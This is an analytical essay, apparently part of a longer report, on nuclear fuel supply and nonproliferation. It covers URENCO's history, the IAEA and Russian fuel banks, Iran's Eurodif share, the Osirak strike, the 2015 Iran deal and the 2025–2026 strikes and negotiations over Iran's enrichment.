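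The partners have also interpreted "peaceful use" broadly. The United States makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that its nuclear weapons need, in the reactors of a civilian power company. The US government classes this as military production and reserves uranium without peaceful-use obligations for it. Bannink reports that URENCO and its governments were still willing to supply these reactors, because they considered electricity the fuel's main purpose and tritium a by-product. Article VI may allow that, since the United States was already a nuclear-weapon state. But a rival of the United States could fairly conclude that URENCO's rules did not guarantee against military use by its partners' allies.

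### The failed sale and renewed growth

By 2013 most of URENCO's owners wanted to sell. The British government held a third of the shares and wanted to reduce its debt. Another third belonged to the German utilities E.ON and RWE, whose country was closing its nuclear power stations. The Dutch government, which held the rest, agreed to sell in May, partly because a buyer would pay more for control of the whole company. URENCO then had a capacity of 16.9 million SWU a year, in theory enough for about 3,500 bombs.

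Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the governments, not the shareholders, guarded the secrets. The Dutch were less confident and wanted the three governments to keep the power to dismiss directors, veto later share sales and take away a shareholder's votes. The other owners and possible buyers replied that those terms would make the shares unattractive. By November 2016 the plan had failed. The owners had found it much easier to separate commercial management from government control when the governments, or companies in their own countries, held all the shares.

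Ownership was still split the same three ways in 2025. By then, business had improved after years of weak demand, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Western utilities to look for alternatives to Russian enrichment. Russia had once been a contractor to URENCO as well as a competitor. Between 1996 and 2009 it took about 100,000 tonnes of URENCO's depleted uranium, officially to enrich it again.

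URENCO announced expansions at Eunice and Almelo in 2023 and started the first new American centrifuges in 2025. It is also moving to higher enrichment. In 2024 the British government committed £196 million to a plant at Capenhurst that will make fuel for new types of reactor, with production planned for 2031. This fuel can contain up to 19.75 percent uranium-235, just within the category of low-enriched uranium. By the formula for separative work, enriching uranium to that level takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, compared with 69 percent for ordinary reactor fuel.

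## Did fuel banks persuade states to give up enrichment?

The URENCO partners wrote rules for enrichment plants they had already decided to build, while fuel banks were meant to stop more countries from wanting such plants. A fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium, or a promise to supply it, for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. A country that can count on fuel for its power stations has less reason to enrich uranium itself. Without an enrichment plant it has no quick route to highly enriched uranium, so its rivals have less to fear.

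Two banks now hold uranium, one in Russia since 2010 and one in Kazakhstan since 2019. There is no public record of any country drawing on either bank or giving up enrichment in return for access. One reason is that the founders needed the support of developing countries, so they stopped asking customers to give up enrichment.

### Reserves, guarantees and shared plants

A physical reserve is uranium stored for release in an emergency. It can help even when every enrichment company refuses to sell, but somebody has to pay for it and some country has to host it. Under a supplier guarantee, companies or governments promise to supply the customer if another supplier fails. This requires no stockpile, but the customer has to trust the promise. A jointly owned plant, such as Eurodif in France, gives each partner a claim to part of the output.

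All three deal with enrichment, which is only one step in making reactor fuel. Enriched uranium usually leaves a plant as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is easy to store and that manufacturers can turn into fuel for many kinds of reactor. It is also the form a government could most easily enrich further for a bomb. Finished fuel would be safer to supply, but manufacturers tailor it to a particular reactor, so a bank could not stock it for everybody. A country that gets uranium from a bank therefore still needs a company willing to make it into fuel.

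### Proposals from the 1950s to 2003

The IAEA could have run a fuel bank from the beginning. Its statute allows members to give it nuclear material, which it can pass on to others, much as Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. It seldom did so, though in several cases in the 1960s the United States transferred ownership of research reactor fuel to the agency, which then transferred ownership to the recipient country without ever handling the fuel, according to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

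Interest grew after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The oil crisis had also led governments to expect many more reactors, along with plants to extract plutonium from used fuel. An IAEA study of regional fuel centers, from 1975 to 1977, found the centers technically sound but raised concerns that they could spread technology and that a host country might obstruct its partners. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, from 1977 to 1980, discussed a fuel bank and a "safety net" of promises among suppliers. An IAEA Committee on Assurances of Supply then worked on the problem until 1987 without agreeing on a mechanism.

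These efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a country must promise to qualify. Countries that planned to use plutonium as fuel also disagreed with those that did not. In the supply committee, many countries without nuclear power rejected any partial deal before agreement on broad principles. Meanwhile, orders for new reactors slowed in much of the developed world, so the expected spread of plutonium plants did not happen and the problem seemed less urgent.

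Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, revived the idea in September 2003, a year after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work. In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment equipment to any country without a working full-scale plant. ElBaradei wanted an approach that went beyond refusing technology. Glaser (2009) points out in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that some non-nuclear states, like the nuclear powers, wanted limits on national plants, in their case because they hoped to abolish nuclear weapons.

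### The expert report of 2005

In June 2004 ElBaradei appointed a group of experts under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards. Their report, INFCIRC/640, came out in February 2005. The members did not all agree that multinational arrangements were desirable, so they set out the arguments for and against each option.

They judged the options by two tests. The first, "assurance of supply", was whether customers would find the arrangement dependable, fairly priced and free of political conditions. The second, "assurance of non-proliferation", was how well it would prevent the theft or diversion of material, the spread of technology, secret parallel programs, and breakout by the host country. The table summarizes their main arguments about enrichment.

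| Option | Assurance of supply | Assurance of non-proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers promise to back each other up | Easy to arrange, but a company's promise may not be credible and its government can still block exports | Good: no technology spreads |
| A group of governments guarantees supply | Firmer, but dependent on the same few supplier countries | Good: no technology spreads |
| The IAEA guarantees supply or owns the uranium | Broader backing, but subject to a Board of 35 governments | Good: no technology spreads |
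| A national plant becomes multinational | Customers would want several plants, in politically different countries | Outside managers and inspectors may help, but could learn sensitive skills |
| Several countries build a new plant | Partners pool money and skills, but the plant may struggle to compete | Partners watch each other, but more people learn the technology unless the host keeps it secret |

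Options that spread no technology leave the customer dependent on existing suppliers, which may be the countries it trusts least. The experts saw this problem in a "virtual" bank, which would consist of promises, and thought it would need real stocks in several trusted places.

They also doubted that most countries needed extra help getting fuel. In two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A fuel guarantee would matter most to a government that had lost its supply for political reasons or feared it would.

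Governments also have reasons to enrich uranium that a fuel guarantee does not address. The IAEA experts listed national prestige, benefits for industry, and the hope of producing more cheaply than existing plants. They suggested that other inducements might satisfy the wish for prestige, but warned that even a very lucrative offer might not dissuade a country determined to get a bomb, the kind its rivals worry about most.

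In return for a guarantee, the experts expected customers to promise not to build or run enrichment plants, at least while the supply contract lasted. Customers would also accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. Rivals could have checked whether customers kept these promises. The banks that Russia and the IAEA later built required neither promise.

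### The reserve and enrichment center at Angarsk

In May 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, where Russia already had a centrifuge plant. Ukraine and Armenia joined later. Members get access to enrichment without receiving the technology and remain free to develop their own fuel industries, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*. The Russian nuclear company Rosatom still advertised the centre as an alternative to "in-house enrichment facilities" in *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015).

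Russia also created a fuel reserve at the same site. People easily confuse it with the enrichment center, but only the reserve needed the approval of the IAEA's Board, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. Under an agreement of March 2010, Russia pays for 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and its upkeep. If a country needs some, the IAEA supplies it at the market price, and the proceeds go toward refilling the reserve, the IAEA announced.

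A country can apply if it has met its non-proliferation obligations and has lost access to the market for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010). A buyer cut off for not paying its bills, for example, would not qualify.

The reserve's weakness is that it is in Russia, one of the largest suppliers. A country that Russia had cut off would need the IAEA to get uranium out of Russia. Ukraine had a stake in the enrichment center, which is also in Russia, but after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 it stopped buying Russian fuel and relied on the American company Westinghouse.

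### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own bank began with private money. In 2006 NTI, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, offered $50 million if governments gave another $100 million. The United States provided nearly $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan gave some money, and the IAEA also counts the country's hosting services as a contribution.

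The bank took nine years to fill after the Board approved it in December 2010. Kazakhstan agreed to host it in August 2015, and the storage building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant opened in August 2017, as reported in The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*. The uranium arrived in October and December 2019. The IAEA also had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China, so the bank is not fully independent of the main supplier countries, even though it is located outside them.

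| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA LEU bank |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Russia | Kazakhstan |
| Owner of the uranium | Russia, until the IAEA supplies it to a customer | IAEA |
| Stock | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Cost or value | About $250 million when agreed | About $150 million |
| Board approval | November 2009 | December 2010 |
| Ready for use | December 2010 | Late 2019 |
| Known withdrawals | None | None |

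The 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan would typically fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or supply three ordinary reloads, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. A reload usually lasts 12 to 18 months, so the bank could keep one such reactor running for about three to four and a half years. NDTV's *Russia creates world's first nuclear fuel bank* reported that Rosatom described its larger stock as enough for only two "refuels" of a similar reactor, though Rosatom was probably counting whole cores. Either stock would be a real help to a country with one reactor but of little use to a country with twenty.

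To use the IAEA bank, a country must show that exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a power reactor and that it cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must also be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA must have found no diversion of that material in its latest safeguards report, and no question about the country's safeguards can be pending before the IAEA's Board. If the country meets these conditions, the director general can approve the release without a new Board vote. The country pays in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to replace the uranium.

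These rules address a concern in the 2005 report that a customer might leave an unreliable supplier only to depend on 35 governments that could disagree over its request. But the IAEA still judges the customer's conduct, so a country under investigation could lose access to the bank just when other suppliers were also refusing to sell to it.

The plant's operator says nobody has asked for the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. As of 2026, no withdrawal has become public since that report. We can infer little about the bank's value from this, because a last resort should rarely be needed.

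Britain offered a guarantee rather than a stockpile, promising in advance to let its enrichers supply a customer that another country had cut off for political reasons. NucNet lists both this guarantee and the Angarsk reserve as IAEA-approved arrangements. The United States also has a reserve, made from surplus military uranium, which it announced in a letter to the IAEA in September 2005.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

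Iran often cites Eurodif as its reason for distrusting promises of fuel. After the oil shock of 1973, France sought customers and capital in the Persian Gulf, and Iran had oil money and wanted reactors. *Oil for Atoms* (2022) describes French nuclear exports to the region as part of an effort to avert a recession.

In February 1975 Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, with a repayment guarantee from the French state. Iran also acquired an indirect 10 percent share in Eurodif by owning 40 percent of Sofidif, a company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. The share entitled Iran to 10 percent of the enriched uranium, according to the French Court of Cassation in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

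Early in 1979, the year of its revolution, Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments. In June the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear program and would stop acquiring enriched uranium. Eurodif opened that same year but never delivered any uranium to Iran.

A long dispute over money followed. Eurodif and Sofidif demanded compensation for the canceled orders, and French courts let them freeze the money France owed on the loan. Iran wanted the loan repaid with interest. By 1991 it had also changed its mind about nuclear power. The foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement that July when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal. France refused, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The newspapers noted that Iran had no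 working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian need for the uranium.

France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, French firms received compensation, and Iran kept its share in Sofidif. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under that year's agreements Iran had no access to the technology and "no right to take enriched uranium". After the UN imposed sanctions in December 2006, France also blocked Iran's dividend.

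In the French view, Iran itself broke the contract, which had expired in 1990 before Iran tried to revive it. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA gave a very different account in a letter published as the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). He found it astonishing that a country could own a tenth of a company, lend $1 billion for the project and receive no enrichment. He also complained that, after the revolution, the United States had stopped a delivery of research reactor fuel that Iran had paid for, Germany had suspended work on fuel for Bushehr, and France had held on to 50 tonnes of Iran's natural uranium.

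The French account is stronger for 1979, because the court record shows Iran canceling its orders. It is less complete for 1991. The contract may well have expired, but the two sides could have written a new one, and France did not want to. The French newspaper *Les Echos* called Iran's request a political problem because France had just announced it would join the NPT. Iran's complaint about Western suppliers also goes beyond Eurodif, since some of the other deliveries had stopped without Iran canceling them.

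The 2005 expert report left out most of this. It praised Eurodif for giving its European partners "irrevocable security of supply" and mentioned Iran mainly as a partner that could not use its share and got most of its investment back. The praise was fair for governments that France trusted, but Iran's experience shows that part ownership gives little protection when the host country controls the plant and relations with it break down.

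The IAEA bank would not have solved Iran's problem either. In 1991 Iran had no power reactor whose fuel a supplier could cut off. After 2003 the IAEA Board was considering Iran's safeguards breaches, which would have made Iran ineligible for the bank's fuel. A fuel bank protects a country against a supplier that cuts it off for unrelated political reasons. Iran feared a cutoff during a dispute over its nuclear program, when its rivals wanted suppliers to be able to refuse.

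### The dispute over Article IV

Many states without nuclear weapons objected to fuel banks even though they had no disputes with their fuel suppliers. They saw the banks as a step toward losing their right to enrich uranium under Article IV of the NPT. The treaty already treated countries with and without nuclear weapons differently. A second division, between fuel suppliers and customers, would leave the profits and skills of enrichment with a few countries. Several of those suppliers had nuclear weapons and, in the critics' view, had made too little progress on disarmament.

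The critics had some legal support. The experts of 2005 concluded that Article IV allows a country that keeps its other promises to run its whole fuel industry nationally. A rule allowing only multinational plants would therefore change the NPT bargain. The experts thought non-nuclear states would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everybody and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm. A treaty ending the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons might also have to come first.

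The Board's votes show how widespread the concern was. In November 2009, 23 members voted for the Russian reserve and eight developing countries voted against it, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. Argentina and Brazil had their own enrichment plants, so they were defending a right they already used. In December 2010, the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. IAEA ownership may have made the second plan easier to accept, although the Board's membership had also changed between the two votes.

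Suppliers replied that participation was voluntary. The IAEA states that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel facilities. Supporters could also argue that a bank makes nuclear power a safer investment for small countries, which would lose money on an enrichment plant. Such plants cost so much to build that they make commercial sense only if they have many reactors to supply or can compete in the world market.

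This reply answers the legal objection well, but it undoes much of the original bargain. A customer can now use the bank and still build an enrichment plant, so a worried neighbor learns very little from the customer's access to the bank. A stricter bank would have offered more reassurance, but probably to fewer countries, and the Board might never have approved it. Attempts to restrict enrichment could also push countries to pursue it. In 2006 Argentina announced that it would revive its old enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which some observers linked to a fear of being placed among the countries not allowed to enrich.

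### Did any state give up enrichment because of a bank?

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to being a state that a fuel bank persuaded to give up enrichment, but American nuclear cooperation is a better explanation for its decision. In 2008 it announced that it would build nuclear power stations without enriching uranium. The United States demanded that promise in return for cooperation, and an agreement between the two countries made it binding in December 2009. The Emirates had already pledged money for the IAEA fuel bank by then, so the prospect of one may have made the decision easier. But the IAEA's Board had not yet approved the bank, and the Emirates went on to buy its fuel through ordinary contracts with several suppliers.

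Armenia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan bought shares in the Angarsk enrichment centre and did not build enrichment plants. They may have valued the access to enriched uranium, but there is little evidence that any of them would otherwise have built a plant. Most countries with nuclear power had never enriched uranium before the banks existed, because buying it was cheaper.

Iran is the clearest evidence against the idea that outside fuel supplies persuade states to give up enrichment. In 2005 Russia offered it a share in a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil if it gave up enriching at home. Arms Control Today described Iran's response as "mixed signals" and suggested that its experience with Eurodif might help explain it. Iran began enriching uranium in 2006 and continued after Russia supplied fuel for the Bushehr reactor. The Hindu reported that Iran's distrust of France was still affecting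 negotiations in October 2009, when Iran tried to exclude France from a deal to supply fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

Iran did once offer to limit enrichment in exchange for fuel for that research reactor. In July 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Iran would not need to enrich uranium to 20 percent if others assured the supply, according to UPI's *Iran ready to suspend uranium enrichment* (2010). The offer did not cover enrichment to lower levels. Neither bank could have supplied the fuel, since both stocked power-reactor fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. The offer suggests that assured fuel can sometimes limit how far a country enriches, even if it does not persuade the country to close its plants. Later proposals for a regional enrichment consortium with Iran were based on the assumption that some enrichment would continue.

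The banks could still help rivals judge a country that decides to enrich. Once emergency fuel is available, fear of a cutoff becomes a weaker excuse for building a plant, though the country could want one for prestige or export income.

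## Has international approval protected nuclear programs from attack?

A government that still fears a rival's nuclear program can bomb it, whatever inspectors report. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor where the IAEA had found nothing wrong. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, ten years after the UN Security Council had endorsed a deal that let Iran enrich uranium. They largely left Iran's power reactor at Bushehr alone, which Russia built and fuels.

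International approval did not stop determined rivals from attacking the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programs. But it affected how other governments reacted to the strike on Iraq, and it may have held off an attack on Iran while the United States supported the nuclear deal. Bushehr has probably survived more because of its fuel arrangements and the danger of bombing a running reactor than because of approval.

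### The strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear work. This approval was narrow because it did not cover Iraq's intentions.

After the attack, IAEA head Sigvard Eklund explained the checks to the UN Security Council (*2288th Meeting*, 1981). France had delivered fuel containing about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly half the amount needed for an implosion bomb. Inspectors examined it on arrival in June 1980 and again in January 1981.

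Iraq could have misused the reactor in two ways. It could have removed the fuel and extracted the uranium, but inspectors counted the fuel elements and checked for dummies. It could also have surrounded the reactor core with natural or depleted uranium, some of which would have turned into plutonium. Eklund thought this might yield up to about 8 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for a bomb. He also thought any inspector who looked at the reactor would see the extra uranium.

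The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) described Osirak as a disguised bomb plant aimed at Israel. Saddam Hussein had encouraged that belief in 1975, when he publicly called the purchase from France the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israel also argued that safeguards would not give it enough warning. Inspectors visited only at intervals, and Iraq could leave the NPT on three months' notice. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for several months.

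Israel attacked on 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up. It said that bombing a running reactor would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Iraq could have made a bomb's worth of plutonium unnoticed. Workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians were always on site, and making the plutonium would have used extra fuel, which only France supplied. Reiter also collects estimates of what the reactor could have produced if Iraq had evaded inspection.

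| Who made the estimate | Plutonium output |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg a year, or 10 kg with uranium around the core |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg a year |
| France | About 4 kg a year |
| Israel | About 8 kg a year |
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | Enough for one bomb in 10 to 30 years |

Israel's figure matches Eklund's upper limit, so Israel and the IAEA disagreed less about what the reactor could do than about whether anyone would notice a diversion and stop it in time. Eklund told the Council that Israel had "evidently not felt assured by our findings".

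On 19 June 1981 all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487*. They condemned Israel's attack, called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, but they imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, but that her government would not approve anything that harmed Israel's basic interests.

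Iraq's good standing with the IAEA probably made this response stronger. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had built without telling the IAEA, and the Council passed no resolution about it. The comparison is imperfect because Syria denied that the building was a reactor and Israel did not admit the attack for years, which made it easier for other governments to stay silent.

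### Did the attack delay an Iraqi bomb?

*Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005) concludes that the strike delayed Iraq's program but did not persuade Saddam to give it up. Reiter examines Jeremy Tamsett's argument that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for Osirak's output, 25 kg of plutonium a year, is far higher than any estimate in the table, and that inspectors or a French fuel cutoff would have stopped production anyway.

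Iraq's nuclear program grew much larger after the attack. In September 1981 Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program expanded from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, helped by technology from West Germany. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

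*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) finds that the Osirak attack set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, but left Iraq with a slower and more difficult way to make material for a weapon. Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam had ordered a weapon as early as December 1979. His source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences, so the evidence for an earlier program is weaker than it first appears.

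The strike on Osirak probably closed off a poor route to a bomb and increased Saddam's desire for one. Any delay was likely small, since the reactor could have produced little plutonium while France controlled its fuel. But Iraq might eventually have started a secret program even without the attack, so nobody can say with confidence that the bombing brought a weapon closer.

The attack also moved Iraq's nuclear work out of the inspectors' sight. Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the NPT, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Iraq successfully deceived the inspectors throughout the 1980s, which gives some support to Israel's distrust of safeguards, although the sites they missed were undeclared and Osirak was declared. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a program underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of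 security.

### What the 2015 deal allowed Iran to do

Iran's nuclear program received far more detailed international approval than Iraq's. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six powers concluded in July 2015, let Iran keep enriching uranium within fixed limits.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Length of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20%, until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
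| Stock of low-enriched uranium, as hexafluoride | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | Under way | None | 15 years |
| American estimate of breakout time | 2 to 3 months | About a year | At least 10 years |

A rough calculation supports the American estimate of a year. One bomb needed about 4,820 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment. Enriching the permitted stockpile, which contained about 200 kg of uranium, had already taken about 950 SWU, leaving about 3,900. Each of Iran's basic IR-1 centrifuges did about 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them could do about 4,000 to 5,100 a year and would have finished the remaining work in nine months to a year.

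The deal gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants and let them monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, which made a secret plant harder to supply. Iran also agreed to rebuild an unfinished reactor at Arak so it would make much less plutonium.

On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution kept permanent members from using the veto, the problem that had divided Baruch and Gromyko, to protect Iran from renewed UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would bring them back.

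Israel was not a party to the deal and never accepted it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it a historic mistake, objecting that Iran would keep its centrifuges and that the main limits would expire. This was a reasonable worry for a rival, because Iran could wait for the limits to end and then lawfully build a large enrichment industry.

Still, there is no public record of an attack damaging Iran's enrichment plants while the United States supported the nuclear deal, between January 2016, when the limits took effect, and May 2018, when President Trump left the deal. Before the deal, the Stuxnet computer attack, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, had destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Explosions damaged Natanz in July 2020 and April 2021. The timing suggests that American approval restrained Israel, although a smaller enrichment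 program also gave Israel less reason to act.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States left the agreement, then began to exceed them. In April 2021, days after the second explosion, it started enriching uranium to 60 percent.

### The dispute over where a consortium would enrich

In April 2025 the United States and Iran began new talks through Omani mediators. They disagreed mainly over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. One suggested compromise was a regional consortium, in which Iran and Arab neighbors such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would jointly own an enrichment plant and share its fuel.

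Iran and the United States had different plants in mind. Iran wanted the shared plant on its own soil, so that its neighbors would become partners in an industry it already had. It considered enrichment a national right and, after its experience with Eurodif, distrusted owning a share in a plant abroad. The American government wanted the consortium to replace Iran's own plants. In late May it reportedly offered to let Iran continue enriching at a low level, but only until a shared plant was ready elsewhere. Trump then announced that the United States would not allow any enrichment, which left the Iranians unsure what he was offering.

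Negotiators also discussed putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. This might have hidden the disagreement for a while, but the island would still have had to belong to some country. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American offer on 4 June.

The United States was asking Iran to do roughly what West Germany had done in the 1970s, when it put its first centrifuge plant in the Netherlands. But West Germany's host was an ally, and West Germany later got a plant at home. Iran had no comparable host. A consortium with Saudi Arabia would have included one of Iran's rivals, but not Israel, the one most likely to attack. Foreign staff in an Iranian plant could have warned Israel of a breakout, but they could not have stopped Iran from expelling them and keeping the centrifuges.

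### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold more talks. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun turning it into weapons. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

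Israel bombed Natanz and other sites, but it had no weapons that could reach the enrichment halls deep inside a mountain at Fordow. On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen of its heaviest bombs on Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles from a submarine at a nuclear site near Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

At the time of the attack, Iran was still a member of the NPT, and Resolution 2231 remained in force until October. But in practice little was left of the approval Iran had received in 2015, because the United States had left the deal, Iran was far over the deal's limits, and the IAEA had just declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The attack is therefore poor evidence about whether compliance protects a program. The Security Council had condemned the 1981 attack but did not condemn these strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt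 to do so.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia, China and Iran refused to recognize them. Iran had cut back its cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer account for its 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. As in Iraq, the attackers had damaged the known plants, and outsiders knew less about what remained.

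### War and negotiation in 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. A ceasefire took hold on 8 April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear program and on sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). They missed the deadline.

Earlier in June the talks had narrowed to four issues, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). These were enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. The memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a temporary sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution would lengthen Iran's breakout time, but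 Iran could enrich the uranium again if it had working centrifuges.

In 2025 the two sides had argued about where a shared plant would stand. By the autumn of 2026 much of the argument was about where the stockpile would go:

- In September Iran offered both to dilute its highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party, according to sources cited by Harisi (2026), in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*.
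- A draft framework reported at the end of October would have sent the uranium to an agreed third country or reduced its enrichment. China might have guaranteed the agreement, according to Ammon News' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026).
- In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, as reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

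The October draft also tried to settle who should go first. An independent body would verify compliance before each phase, so that neither side made a large concession without a matching one. The Baruch Plan had not given the Soviet Union that protection. But Qatari mediators were still trying to restore a ceasefire when the draft appeared, and neither government had adopted it.

The Israeli news site Walla (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, reported that the United States was ready to let Iran enrich uranium on its own soil under a Pakistani-Qatari proposal. That would remove the main obstacle to the 2025 consortium, but the claim comes from a single outlet. The reported terms cover Iranian enrichment, money and the naval blockade, but not a shared plant.

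The talks had stalled over the stockpile by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). A senior official told Reuters that Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. In early December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi softened this position slightly, saying that confidence-building measures could also open the way to technical talks about the demands, and that Iran was ready for either diplomacy or war.

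### Why Bushehr was treated differently

Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, has been connected to the grid since 2011. Under a 2005 agreement, Iran must return the spent fuel to Russia once it has cooled.

| | Bushehr | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Produces electricity | Enriches uranium | Enriched uranium inside a mountain |
| Source of fuel or technology | Russia | Iranian centrifuges, first based on Pakistani designs | Iranian centrifuges |
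| How the IAEA learned of it | Iran declared it | An opposition group exposed it in 2002 | Iran declared it in 2009, days before Western leaders exposed it |
| Under the 2015 deal | Could keep running | Could enrich to 3.67% | Could not enrich |
| In June 2025 | Not hit | Bombed by Israel and the United States | Bombed, mainly by the United States |

IAEA approval cannot explain the difference, because all three sites were under safeguards. But only Bushehr had the consent of the United States, the most powerful of the rival states. The United States had opposed the project in the 1990s, but in 2006 the Security Council exempted light-water reactors like Bushehr from its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear program. The next year President George W. Bush supported Russia's fuel deliveries, arguing that they showed Iran had no need to enrich uranium. American approval thus followed from the fuel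 arrangement and may have done little by itself to protect the reactor.

The technical case for sparing Bushehr is good. A reactor of its size produces roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year, far more than Osirak could have made, but the plutonium is contained in highly radioactive spent fuel, and Iran has no known plant to extract it. At Natanz and Fordow, by contrast, Iran had the machines to make weapons-grade uranium directly. Inspectors can count Bushehr's fuel assemblies, and sending them to Russia would remove the plutonium from Iran. While the spent fuel cools in Iran, however, the arrangement depends on Iran keeping its promise to send it.

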